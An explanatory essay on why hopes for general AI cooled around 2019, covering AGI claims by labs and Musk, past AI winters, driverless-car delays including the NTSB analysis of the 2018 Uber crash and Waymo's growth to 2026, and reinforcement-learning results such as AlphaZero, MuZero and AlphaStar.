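# Why expectations of general AI cooled in the 2010s, and what AI could and could not do at the end of 2019

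## The claims made for AI in the 2010s, and the mood at the end of 2019

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most or all intellectual tasks about as well as people. Computer scientists have envisioned such a machine since the 1950s, and in the 2010s a few well-funded laboratories said they aimed to build one. On 12 January 2020, Sam Shead (2020) asked in the BBC article *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* whether the enthusiasm of those years was running out. An AI winter is a period when interest in AI research and funding for it fall sharply after expectations are not met.

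The BBC called the 2010s "arguably the hottest AI summer on record". Laboratories and academics had said that AGI would one day exist, but people took such talk "less and less seriously as the decade went on", and at the end of 2019 the best computers still excelled only at a narrow range of tasks. Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, described "a general feeling of plateau". Gary Marcus, a New York University researcher and long-standing critic of the dominant methods, thought that they "can only carry us so far". Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to invent those methods, said that certain companies that stood to gain had overhyped them. An anonymous researcher saw the field entering a particularly sceptical time about AGI, while the public had come to think of AI as sinister.

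Few of the people interviewed wanted to call this a winter. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, preferred "AI autumn", and several others agreed with him. Koray Kavukcuoglu, vice president of research at the London laboratory DeepMind, did not share the gloom and expected the next decade to bring "renewed efforts to generalise the capabilities of AI systems", partly with methods that had already worked. Neil Lawrence, who had just left Amazon for Cambridge, thought AI was still in its "wonder years". Both men had ties to DeepMind, which employed Kavukcuoglu and funded Lawrence's chair. Marcus, meanwhile, was running his own company, Robust AI.

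The BBC's article is useful evidence of the mood but thin evidence of what machines could do, since it rests on the opinions of eleven people and includes no test results or survey. The worry extended beyond the BBC's interviewees. In March 2020 AIhub (2020), a website run for AI researchers, brought together seven experts to discuss claims of a coming winter. But eight days after the BBC's article, Kahn (2020) wrote in *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* that AGI "was never a business plan—until now". He reported that large companies had started to fund AGI research in earnest, even though many computer scientists thought the goal was decades away at best.

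### Narrow AI, general AI and how the systems learn

A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Kahn's examples are the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the software that unlocks a phone when it detects the owner's face, and the programs that route Amazon's orders. He noted that no other kind of AI existed in January 2020.

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter when judging how near it is. The BBC used the term for machines "just as smart as humans across the board". Kahn emphasized learning, describing a single piece of software that could pick up almost any task, perhaps from one demonstration. The laboratory OpenAI used an economic test, based on performance at most kinds of valuable work. A program that did most office jobs well might pass the economic test but still be unable to learn an unfamiliar skill from one demonstration. In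 April 2024, O'Brien was still asking, in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence, but what is AGI*, who would decide when a company had achieved it.

Most of the decade's progress came from neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain. A network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Given the pixels of a photograph, the network produces a label such as "cat". Before training, the labels are worthless. Training means comparing the network's output with the right answer on many examples, each time slightly adjusting the connections to reduce the error. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks of many layers. According to OpenAI (2015), engineers now designed a structure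 that data could shape into many different algorithms, instead of writing a new algorithm by hand for each problem.

The procedure needs a lot of data. Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, estimated that software that tags photographs needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and that speech recognition needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

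In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, without being given the right answers. DeepMind made its name this way in 2013 with a program that taught itself to play seven Atari video games and, as Kahn recounted, outplayed people at three of them.

Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems on which they compare systems with each other and with people. ImageNet, the best known of the decade, tests whether a program can identify pictures of 1,000 kinds of object, and a deep network's unprecedented score on it in 2012 did much to start the boom. Researchers want a high score to reflect generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. In 2018 Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* gave the example of a machine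 trained on photographs of house cats, which can identify more house cats but cannot extend what it has learned to a lion. Benchmarks like ImageNet mostly tested systems on new examples of familiar categories, while people who hoped for AGI wanted systems that could apply what they had learned to unfamiliar ones.

### The two earlier winters

People took talk of another AI winter seriously in 2020 because the field had already been through two. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A year later an official American report concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government stopped paying for it. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill did similar damage to AI research as a whole in Britain. The first winter lasted from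 about 1974 to 1980. Companies revived the field in the 1980s with expert systems, which applied rules written by people, and with specialised workstations called Lisp machines. The market for those workstations collapsed in 1987, and the second winter lasted well into the 1990s.

Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who set up Facebook's AI laboratory, said AI winters began because "people claimed things they couldn't deliver", a remark Popular Science repeated in 2018. If he is right, the wording and dates of the claims made in the 2010s matter.

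### Who said that AGI was near

DeepMind began in London in 2010. Its leader, Demis Hassabis, was a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. According to *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence*, he initially planned to borrow the brain's broad methods of processing information without copying its physical wiring. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about £400m. The BBC reported that DeepMind's website then carried the mission statement "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else."

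Agence France-Presse's report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) quoted the same one-page website more soberly, giving the company's aim as "to build powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". In City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*, Hassabis commented on the sale by talking about using machine learning on "some of society's toughest problems". DeepMind stated an aim but gave no year for achieving it. Even in the BBC's report, the company spoke of AGI "at some point in the future".

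The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later in 2014. The BBC said the book predicted a world with machines firmly in control, which is blunter than what Bostrom wrote. He argued mainly about what would follow if machines surpassed people, and his argument did not depend on a particular date.

Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and an early investor in DeepMind, spoke about AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. Live Science's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* quotes him as saying that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that "we are summoning the demon". About three weeks later he went further and gave a timeframe, in a comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge. The International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence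 in 5 Years* preserved the comment, in which Musk wrote that progress was "incredibly fast" and that he was "not referring to narrow AI". He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or ten years at most.

That was a forecast of danger, and Musk did not say that human-level AI would exist by 2019. But he had ruled out narrow AI, so readers could hardly avoid concluding that he meant it would. Benson (2014) reported the forecast on 16 November under the headline *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us in the next five years*. The five years ended two months before the BBC's article appeared. In July 2017, Musk told American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". According to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*, he claimed to have access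 to the most advanced systems and called for swift government intervention.

OpenAI, which Musk founded in December 2015 with the investor Sam Altman and others, was much more cautious about predicting dates. In their announcement, the founders wrote that existing systems had "impressive but narrow capabilities". They recalled that researchers had once wrongly expected solving chess to lead to human-level intelligence, and had ended up with programs that searched through huge numbers of moves. They said this history made it "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach".

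In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI explicitly committed itself to AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It described the timeline as uncertain. It also promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI did not claim that any project had reached that point.

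Andrew Ng, who then led AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, made a different kind of bold claim in November 2016. His rule of thumb was that if a mental task takes a typical person less than a second of thought, "we can probably automate it using AI either now or in the ...". His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. Ng was optimistic about narrow AI in the short term, but he said of anything more ambitious that there was "still no clear path yet to this goal". Four months later he told Lynch (2017) that AI was "still extremely limited" compared with human intelligence.

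The laboratories named AGI as a goal, Musk gave a timescale for the danger, and Ng promised modest results soon. This complicates the BBC's story. DeepMind and OpenAI had not missed a deadline for AGI by the end of 2019, because neither organisation had publicly set one in these statements. The narrowness of AI systems cannot by itself have been the disappointment either, because OpenAI's founders had already called the systems of 2015 narrow, in the middle of the boom. But the two laboratories had let people infer a good deal from the size of their ambition. Altman told Microsoft's chief executive in July 2019 that AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history", and people could easily take this claim about AGI's importance to mean that it was near.

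LeCun set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013 with the explicit goal of human-like intelligence. But in January 2020 Jerome Pesenti, who headed all of the company's AI work, told Kahn "I don't believe in AGI" (Kahn 2020, *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems? Not so much*). Pesenti thought AGI was "a bad term", denied that human intelligence is a single general-purpose system, and disliked the association with the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people. He preferred goals for learning, such as software that could carry skills from one task to another or manage with less data.

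Those goals are fairly close to what others meant by progress towards AGI, so he was partly objecting to the word. Some people may have been taking AGI less seriously, but the leaders of the laboratories pursuing it were not. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, restated the AGI mission in *The OpenAI Mission* when the laboratory created a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI that July. In a survey of AGI projects, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) listed DeepMind and OpenAI among the four largest, along with two academic brain projects in Lausanne.

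### What "plateau" could mean

Rieser's phrase could mean at least three things: that AI systems had stopped becoming more capable, that current methods had a limit, or that expectations had fallen. Any one of these could be true without the others. The BBC's remark that computers still excelled only at narrow tasks does not show whether any of them is true, because it describes what computers could do by 2019, not how fast they were improving.

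If capability had stopped rising, the best systems of 2019 would have scored no better than those of a year or two earlier on the same tests, despite continued effort, and this would have been true across several kinds of task. Scores can also flatten near the maximum because a benchmark has run out of hard questions. A missed deadline is weak evidence of a stall, since a product can improve every year and still fall short of what its maker promised. Capability does not appear to have stood still in 2019. Kahn listed three results from OpenAI alone: a team of programs that beat the reigning champions at the video game Dota 2, a language program that continued a few sentences into several coherent paragraphs, and a robot hand that could unscramble a Rubik's cube. All three were narrow feats, and their significance is a separate question.

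A ceiling on current methods is harder to establish, because systems may keep improving for years before they reach it. Marcus believed there was one. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, concluded from 25 years of research papers that the era of deep learning "may come to an end". Edward Grefenstette, a Facebook researcher who had worked at DeepMind, made the narrower claim to the BBC that more data and computing had brought impressive advances, but that this approach was "not appropriate or scalable for every problem". Pesenti's forecast that computing costs would stop progress also implied a ceiling, although the limit he had in mind was partly financial. Altman, at OpenAI, took the opposite view, saying that training larger models "keeps letting us solve seemingly impossible tasks". Kahn found few researchers outside the company who agreed.

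A method would have a ceiling if some specific ability stayed out of reach while networks, data and computing all grew many times over, and a different method then supplied it. Failure at one size proves little, since a larger system may succeed. If later systems of the same basic kind gain the ability mainly by growing, the method had no ceiling at that point. A later system that succeeds with both a much larger network and a new technique would be harder to interpret, because both sides could claim it.

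Showing that expectations fell requires asking comparable groups of people the same question at two dates. The BBC's interviews cover a single moment, and most of the speakers were describing how the field felt to them. Surveys of researchers are better evidence. Spending is an ambiguous measure, because a company may fund AGI research without believing in AGI. David Smith, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Kahn that the race was partly about "the perception of being a technology leader", which helps a company to sell cloud computing and recruit engineers. Expectations can also fall while the technology improves, if the promises were large enough. The promises with dates were mostly about products, the most expensive of which was the driverless car.

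## Driverless cars: the missed deadlines of 2019

General Motors had promised to put driverless taxis on the road by the end of 2019. In July of that year Dan Ammann, the head of its driverless subsidiary Cruise, abandoned that deadline. He said Cruise could not validate the cars' performance and safety in time (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Ammann had been president of General Motors when the company set the target about eighteen months earlier, and had said that the cars could "change the world". He gave no new date but said that something was "around the corner".

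Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had planned to open the first driverless ride-hailing service before the end of 2018, but it missed that deadline. When 2019 began, only about 400 test families in suburban Phoenix could use the service, and all its minivans still had drivers.

Ford had chosen 2021, a date that KVIA's *Self-driving cars* (2019), a CNN article, called more cautious. In April 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the company had overestimated how soon driverless cars would arrive. Ford still had no driverless taxi service by the end of 2021. Nissan and Toyota had promised self-driving cars for 2020 about five years in advance, when the hype was at its peak. IEEE Spectrum (2020) judged those promises "far too rosy".

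By then many companies had changed their goal. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 5 car can drive itself in any conditions, while a Level 4 car can only do so in a set area or in certain weather. Neither relies on a human driver as a backup. Lauren Isaac of EasyMile, which makes driverless shuttles for airports and campuses, told IEEE Spectrum that developers had turned from Level 5 to Level 4 and now expected slow, incremental progress.

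Daimler, the parent of Mercedes-Benz, said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. In November 2019 its chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check". The company had found it harder than expected to make the cars safe, and was starting to question how much money they would earn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) noted the change in his yearly review of technology forecasts.

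In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020, with fares well below Uber's. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter that they would eat every Tesla robotaxi in service at the end of 2020. Tesla did not open a taxi service until 2025.

Matthew Johnson-Roberson, who had worked on autonomous vehicles since a Pentagon-sponsored race in 2004, told CNN that robotaxis "have been three years away for probably the last five years". He was still amazed at the progress.

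### How a driverless car works

A driverless car continually senses its surroundings, classifies the objects in them, predicts where those objects will go, and plans a path that avoids them. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes in unusual detail one such system, which Uber had fitted to a Volvo.

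The Volvo carried one lidar unit on its roof, which measured distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses and reached more than 100 metres in every direction. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, at up to 180 metres. The car also had eleven cameras, and the forward camera was used to read signs and traffic lights as well. The system would start only on test routes that Uber's staff had previously driven by hand to record a detailed map. The car found its position by matching what its sensors detected to that map.

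Software then combined the readings and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Deep learning is good at this kind of labelling, and KVIA credited breakthroughs in it for the rapid progress of driverless cars early in the decade.

Uber's software relied on the labels to predict where objects would go. It gave most classes of object a typical goal; for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, a record of its past positions, to project possible paths. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. If a projected path crossed the car's own, the planning software changed the car's speed or steering.

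An error early in this chain can cause errors in every later step. IEEE Spectrum described a comparison by the data company Scale, using recordings from the driverless-car firm Aptiv. When Scale used camera images alone, without lidar, it sometimes outlined vehicles inaccurately, and its predictions of where they would go next were worse.

### Why rare situations dominate the difficulty

Most driving is routine, and a company can easily record millions of examples of it, but driverless cars have trouble with unusual situations. Bryan Salesky, who ran Ford's driverless affiliate Argo AI, said, "You see all kinds of crazy things on the road," and added that they were "not all that infrequent". According to *Driverless Cars Stall*, a review of the industry's year, the hazards of city driving were so diverse, and the most dangerous ones so rare, that engineers had not worked out how to build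 models that could handle them. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use, which was also a problem in image recognition. Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, thought that cars would need a technological leap before they could handle novel situations gracefully.

A short calculation shows why driving more miles does not quickly solve the problem. Suppose that one kind of dangerous situation comes up once in every 100 million miles on average, which is roughly how often someone dies on American roads. Suppose also that a car's software fails whenever it meets that situation. A fleet that drives *n* miles should expect *n*/100,000,000 failures. If the encounters are independent of one another, the probability that the fleet has no failure at all is

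P(no failure) = e^(−*n*/100,000,000).

Waymo reached 10 million miles on public roads in October 2018. By the formula, a fleet with this fatal flaw would have a chance of e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of driving that distance without meeting the situation that exposes it. Even if the situation came up ten times as often, the fleet would have a 37 per cent chance of never meeting it. To be 95 per cent confident that failures are rarer than one in 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a failure, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. It would also have to leave the software unchanged during those miles, or show that its changes had made nothing worse.

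The same arithmetic explains Salesky's remark. If there were 1,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles on average, a car would meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average, so odd situations would be fairly common. Yet after 10 million miles the fleet would have met only about 95 of the kinds. Engineers can simulate the others they think of, but the car has to generalise to handle the rest.

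### Waymo's service in Chandler

Waymo came closest to keeping its promise. In 2019 it began carrying passengers with no driver in the vehicle in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb of about 250,000 people. According to Brooks, the service had 1,500 monthly users by the end of the year and had given about 100,000 rides in total. That total probably includes many rides with a driver, since every minivan still had one at the start of the year.

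Waymo placed considerable restrictions on the service. It started with a few hundred people whom it had already approved for rides with a safety driver. It forbade them to discuss anything that went wrong, so outsiders could not tell how well the cars worked. A remote employee watched every ride, although one person could monitor several cars. The taxis also stopped running when it rained, when demand for taxis is highest in most cities. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, had said that autonomous vehicles would probably never be able to drive in all conditions.

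Brooks did not count this as a driverless taxi service, partly because of the remote staff and because Chandler was not a major city. Oliver Cameron, who ran a smaller driverless-car company called Voyage, told CNN that the service was "a massive achievement", but he was unsure whether Waymo could extend its approach across the country at a reasonable cost.

### The death in Tempe

The Volvo that the NTSB described was the car that killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a place without a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with one Uber employee in the driver's seat. The sensors worked. Radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her during those seconds:

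| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
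| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the system was not designed to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded its tracking history each time the label changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software applied the usual goal for a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along her lane.

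At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, and the engineers had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software instead sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

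The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. While the car was moving, she had spent about a third of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. The investigators also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and it had no effective safeguard against inattentive operators. Less than five months before the crash, it had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019).

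People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this death was not simply an example of the rare events in the calculation. Uber's fleet had driven that 11-mile route about 50,000 times, more than half a million miles, and nobody had fixed the gap in the design. Engineers had chosen to discard the history and to include the one-second delay, so the crash is stronger evidence of how much a development team can overlook than of the limits of deep learning. It does show how little the system understood of what it tracked. In 2016 Andrew Ng had listed deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian among the quick judgements that AI could soon automate. Uber's software had more than five seconds to make that judgement, but it couldn't do so without first labelling the pedestrian correctly.

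Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking cannot prevent a crash. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this claim about a crash that its engineers by then knew in detail.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

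Waymo has grown far beyond Chandler. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the company announced it was gradually opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the service to 14 cities. The best ride figures come from California's regulator and cover only that state. They show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo now provides about as many rides in California every two days as it had provided in total by the end of 2019. But its cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so Cameron's question about cost remains open.

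On 24 September 2026 Waymo published safety figures for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. It reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company produced these numbers itself, but Quartz (2026) noted in July that its safety research, including work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

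These miles are enough for a useful comparison of ordinary injuries. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes. If that is an 82 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,030 and Waymo's cars had about 185, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. The miles are too few for a confident comparison of deaths, because at one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only two or three over the same distance.

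Cruise was the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. General Motors suspended Cruise's operations late that year and disbanded the company in December 2024, as Brooks (2026) recounted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

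Tesla opened its service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee monitoring from the front passenger seat of each. In early 2026 it began to offer some rides without the monitor. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentioned claims, not officially confirmed, that the monitors were now following in separate cars. By August the Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors aboard, though Bonk (2026) still hedged in the headline *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. On 3 September Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles with no monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. The total had grown rapidly from a small base, but it was less than half a per cent of Waymo's. By the calculation above,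 we can learn almost nothing about the rate of fatal crashes from a million miles.

### Brooks's forecasts and the dispute over remote help

On 1 January 2018, when most companies still stood by their early dates, Brooks published forecasts about driverless cars, deep learning and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. For each of several driverless services, he gave a date before which he thought it would not exist. The first driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, would come no earlier than 2021 (his January 2020 copy of the forecasts has 2022). Similar services, using cars that people drove at other times, would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025 and 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. A service that could pick people up and drop them anywhere, even within a restricted area, would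 come no earlier than 2032.

Brooks thinks these forecasts have held up well. He also keeps a list of twenty predictions by executives, as they stood in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His own forecasts had an advantage, because a "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens sooner. His forecast for 2032 is the most at risk. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service already "looks and feels like" what he had described. He did not count the forecast as wrong, because Waymo's cars could still call on people for help.

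Brooks judges the cars by what the companies originally promised. A Level 4 car is supposed to need no human rescue within its area, yet Waymo employs remote staff who look through a car's cameras and tell it what to do, and it pays gig workers to deal with problems such as doors that passengers leave open. Cruise admitted that people had intervened a few per cent of the time. Brooks concluded that this was "NOT DRIVERLESS". He has an interest here because his company Robust AI, where Gary Marcus also worked, sells warehouse robots that he says operate without remote help.

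Waymo calls its rides "fully autonomous", and the description has some merit, because the remote staff can be seen as more like dispatchers than drivers. Brooks himself accepts that they give a car high-level instructions rather than steering it in real time. The car still does the driving from one second to the next, including any braking or swerving too urgent for a remote worker.

A power cut that put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars could depend on the staff. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that this was safe. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, by Waymo's account, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo paused the service and said it would update the software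 so that the cars could act more decisively in a power cut. The calculation above treats encounters as independent, so it leaves out the danger of an unusual situation that affects the whole fleet at once, as this one did.

A month earlier, Brooks had seen a smaller problem outside his own house. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a lorry on a steep, narrow street, and a Waymo with nobody in it tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of the car to make it back away. It eventually turned round and left, and the way it did so made him think a remote worker had intervened. He argued that a human driver would have seen what was going on and turned round at once.

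In Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks loosened his definition to count services with remote operators towards his forecast about 50 cities, but still declared the forecast safe. By the middle of 2026, he expected Waymo to have ten cities by the end of the year and thought it could not grow fivefold in 2027, especially as it had withdrawn its cars from freeways in May after several safety incidents. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September, so it would need to grow by a factor of about three and a half to reach 50, which still looks unlikely.

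Progress in this field plainly resumed after the plateau of 2019, whatever one calls the service. It is less clear how far the cars have overcome the difficulty with novel situations that Domingos described, because those are the situations in which people help them. Brooks thinks that a person intervenes every few miles, though he says the companies do not advertise the number. If he is right, the cars still rely on people for much of their ability to deal with the unexpected, but if interventions are much rarer, they can mostly deal with it themselves.

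## Game-playing systems and a robot hand: mastery without transfer

Reinforcement learning produced some of the most famous AI results of the 2010s in games. A board game is much easier to practise than driving, because engineers cannot rehearse most of what a driverless car will meet on the road. The game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can lose millions of times without hurting anyone. Critics argued that these systems showed almost no transfer, the ability to apply what they learned in one task to another with little or no retraining.

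### How AlphaZero learned

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a new program called AlphaZero.

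AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network produces a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, the program tries out several hundred continuations, favouring moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has not yet tried often. It then converts the number of times it tried each first move into a second set of probabilities, **π**, and uses these to pick its move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1.

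Training then adjusts the network's connections, θ, to reduce the error

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the network predicted the result correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages very strong connections, and *c* sets how much it counts. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.1, but 480 of the search's 800 continuations went through that move because it kept leading to good positions. Training pushes the network's probability towards 0.6. When a similar position comes up, the network gives the move a higher probability from the start, so the search can look further ahead. Each search gives the network slightly better probabilities to learn from, and the better network improves the next search.

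After four hours of training, AlphaZero's chess rating passed that of Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo and lost eight. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's strength came from choosing which moves to consider.

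DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of chess games at about 20 million after four hours and 44 million after nine. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

The method generalized across all three board games with almost the same settings, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

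### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out which position would follow each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, November 2019) argued that this need had kept planning programs out of robotics, industrial control and digital assistants, where nobody can write down exact rules. The paper presented MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules.

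MuZero first converts what it observes, such as a board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each move it considers, it calculates a new hidden state and the reward it expects. From any hidden state it can also calculate move probabilities and a predicted result, as AlphaZero does from a position. If *a*ₖ is the *k*th move in a line that MuZero is considering, then

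*s*₀ = *h*(observations), (*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ), (**p**ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *f*(*s*ₖ).

DeepMind trained the functions *h*, *g* and *f* together on short sequences from games MuZero had played, to predict the actual rewards, the final results and the moves the search selected. A hidden state did not have to look like a real board, so it could leave out anything that made no difference to good play.

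MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, where planning programs had done badly. Its median score was 2,041, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. MuZero used 20 billion frames of each game to reach that score, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A second version used 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of play, and had a median score of 731.

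MuZero could plan without being given a game's rules, but it still needed a working copy of each game to practise in, and the model it learned in place of the rules was not always accurate. In Go, it kept improving when it had more time to search. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at about 100 continuations, which the researchers thought might be due to errors in the model.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

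StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games with many professional players. They are harder for a program than chess in some ways, because players act in real time and cannot see most of what their opponents are doing.

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. In a simplified setting, a version trained without human data had a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. With full use of the human data, the rating was 1,540.

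AlphaStar then improved through reinforcement learning. In ordinary self-play, a program can cycle through strategies without getting any better, as DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explained with rock-paper-scissors. A program that mostly plays rock will learn to beat itself with paper, then paper with scissors, and then scissors with rock. DeepMind therefore set up a league of players. The main ones tried to beat everyone, while others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main players or in the whole league. DeepMind regularly saved copies of them all as further opponents, and by the end the league had almost 900 players.

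In October 2019 DeepMind reported in *Nature* that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft's public server, with each of the game's three races. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 European players. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, as people do.

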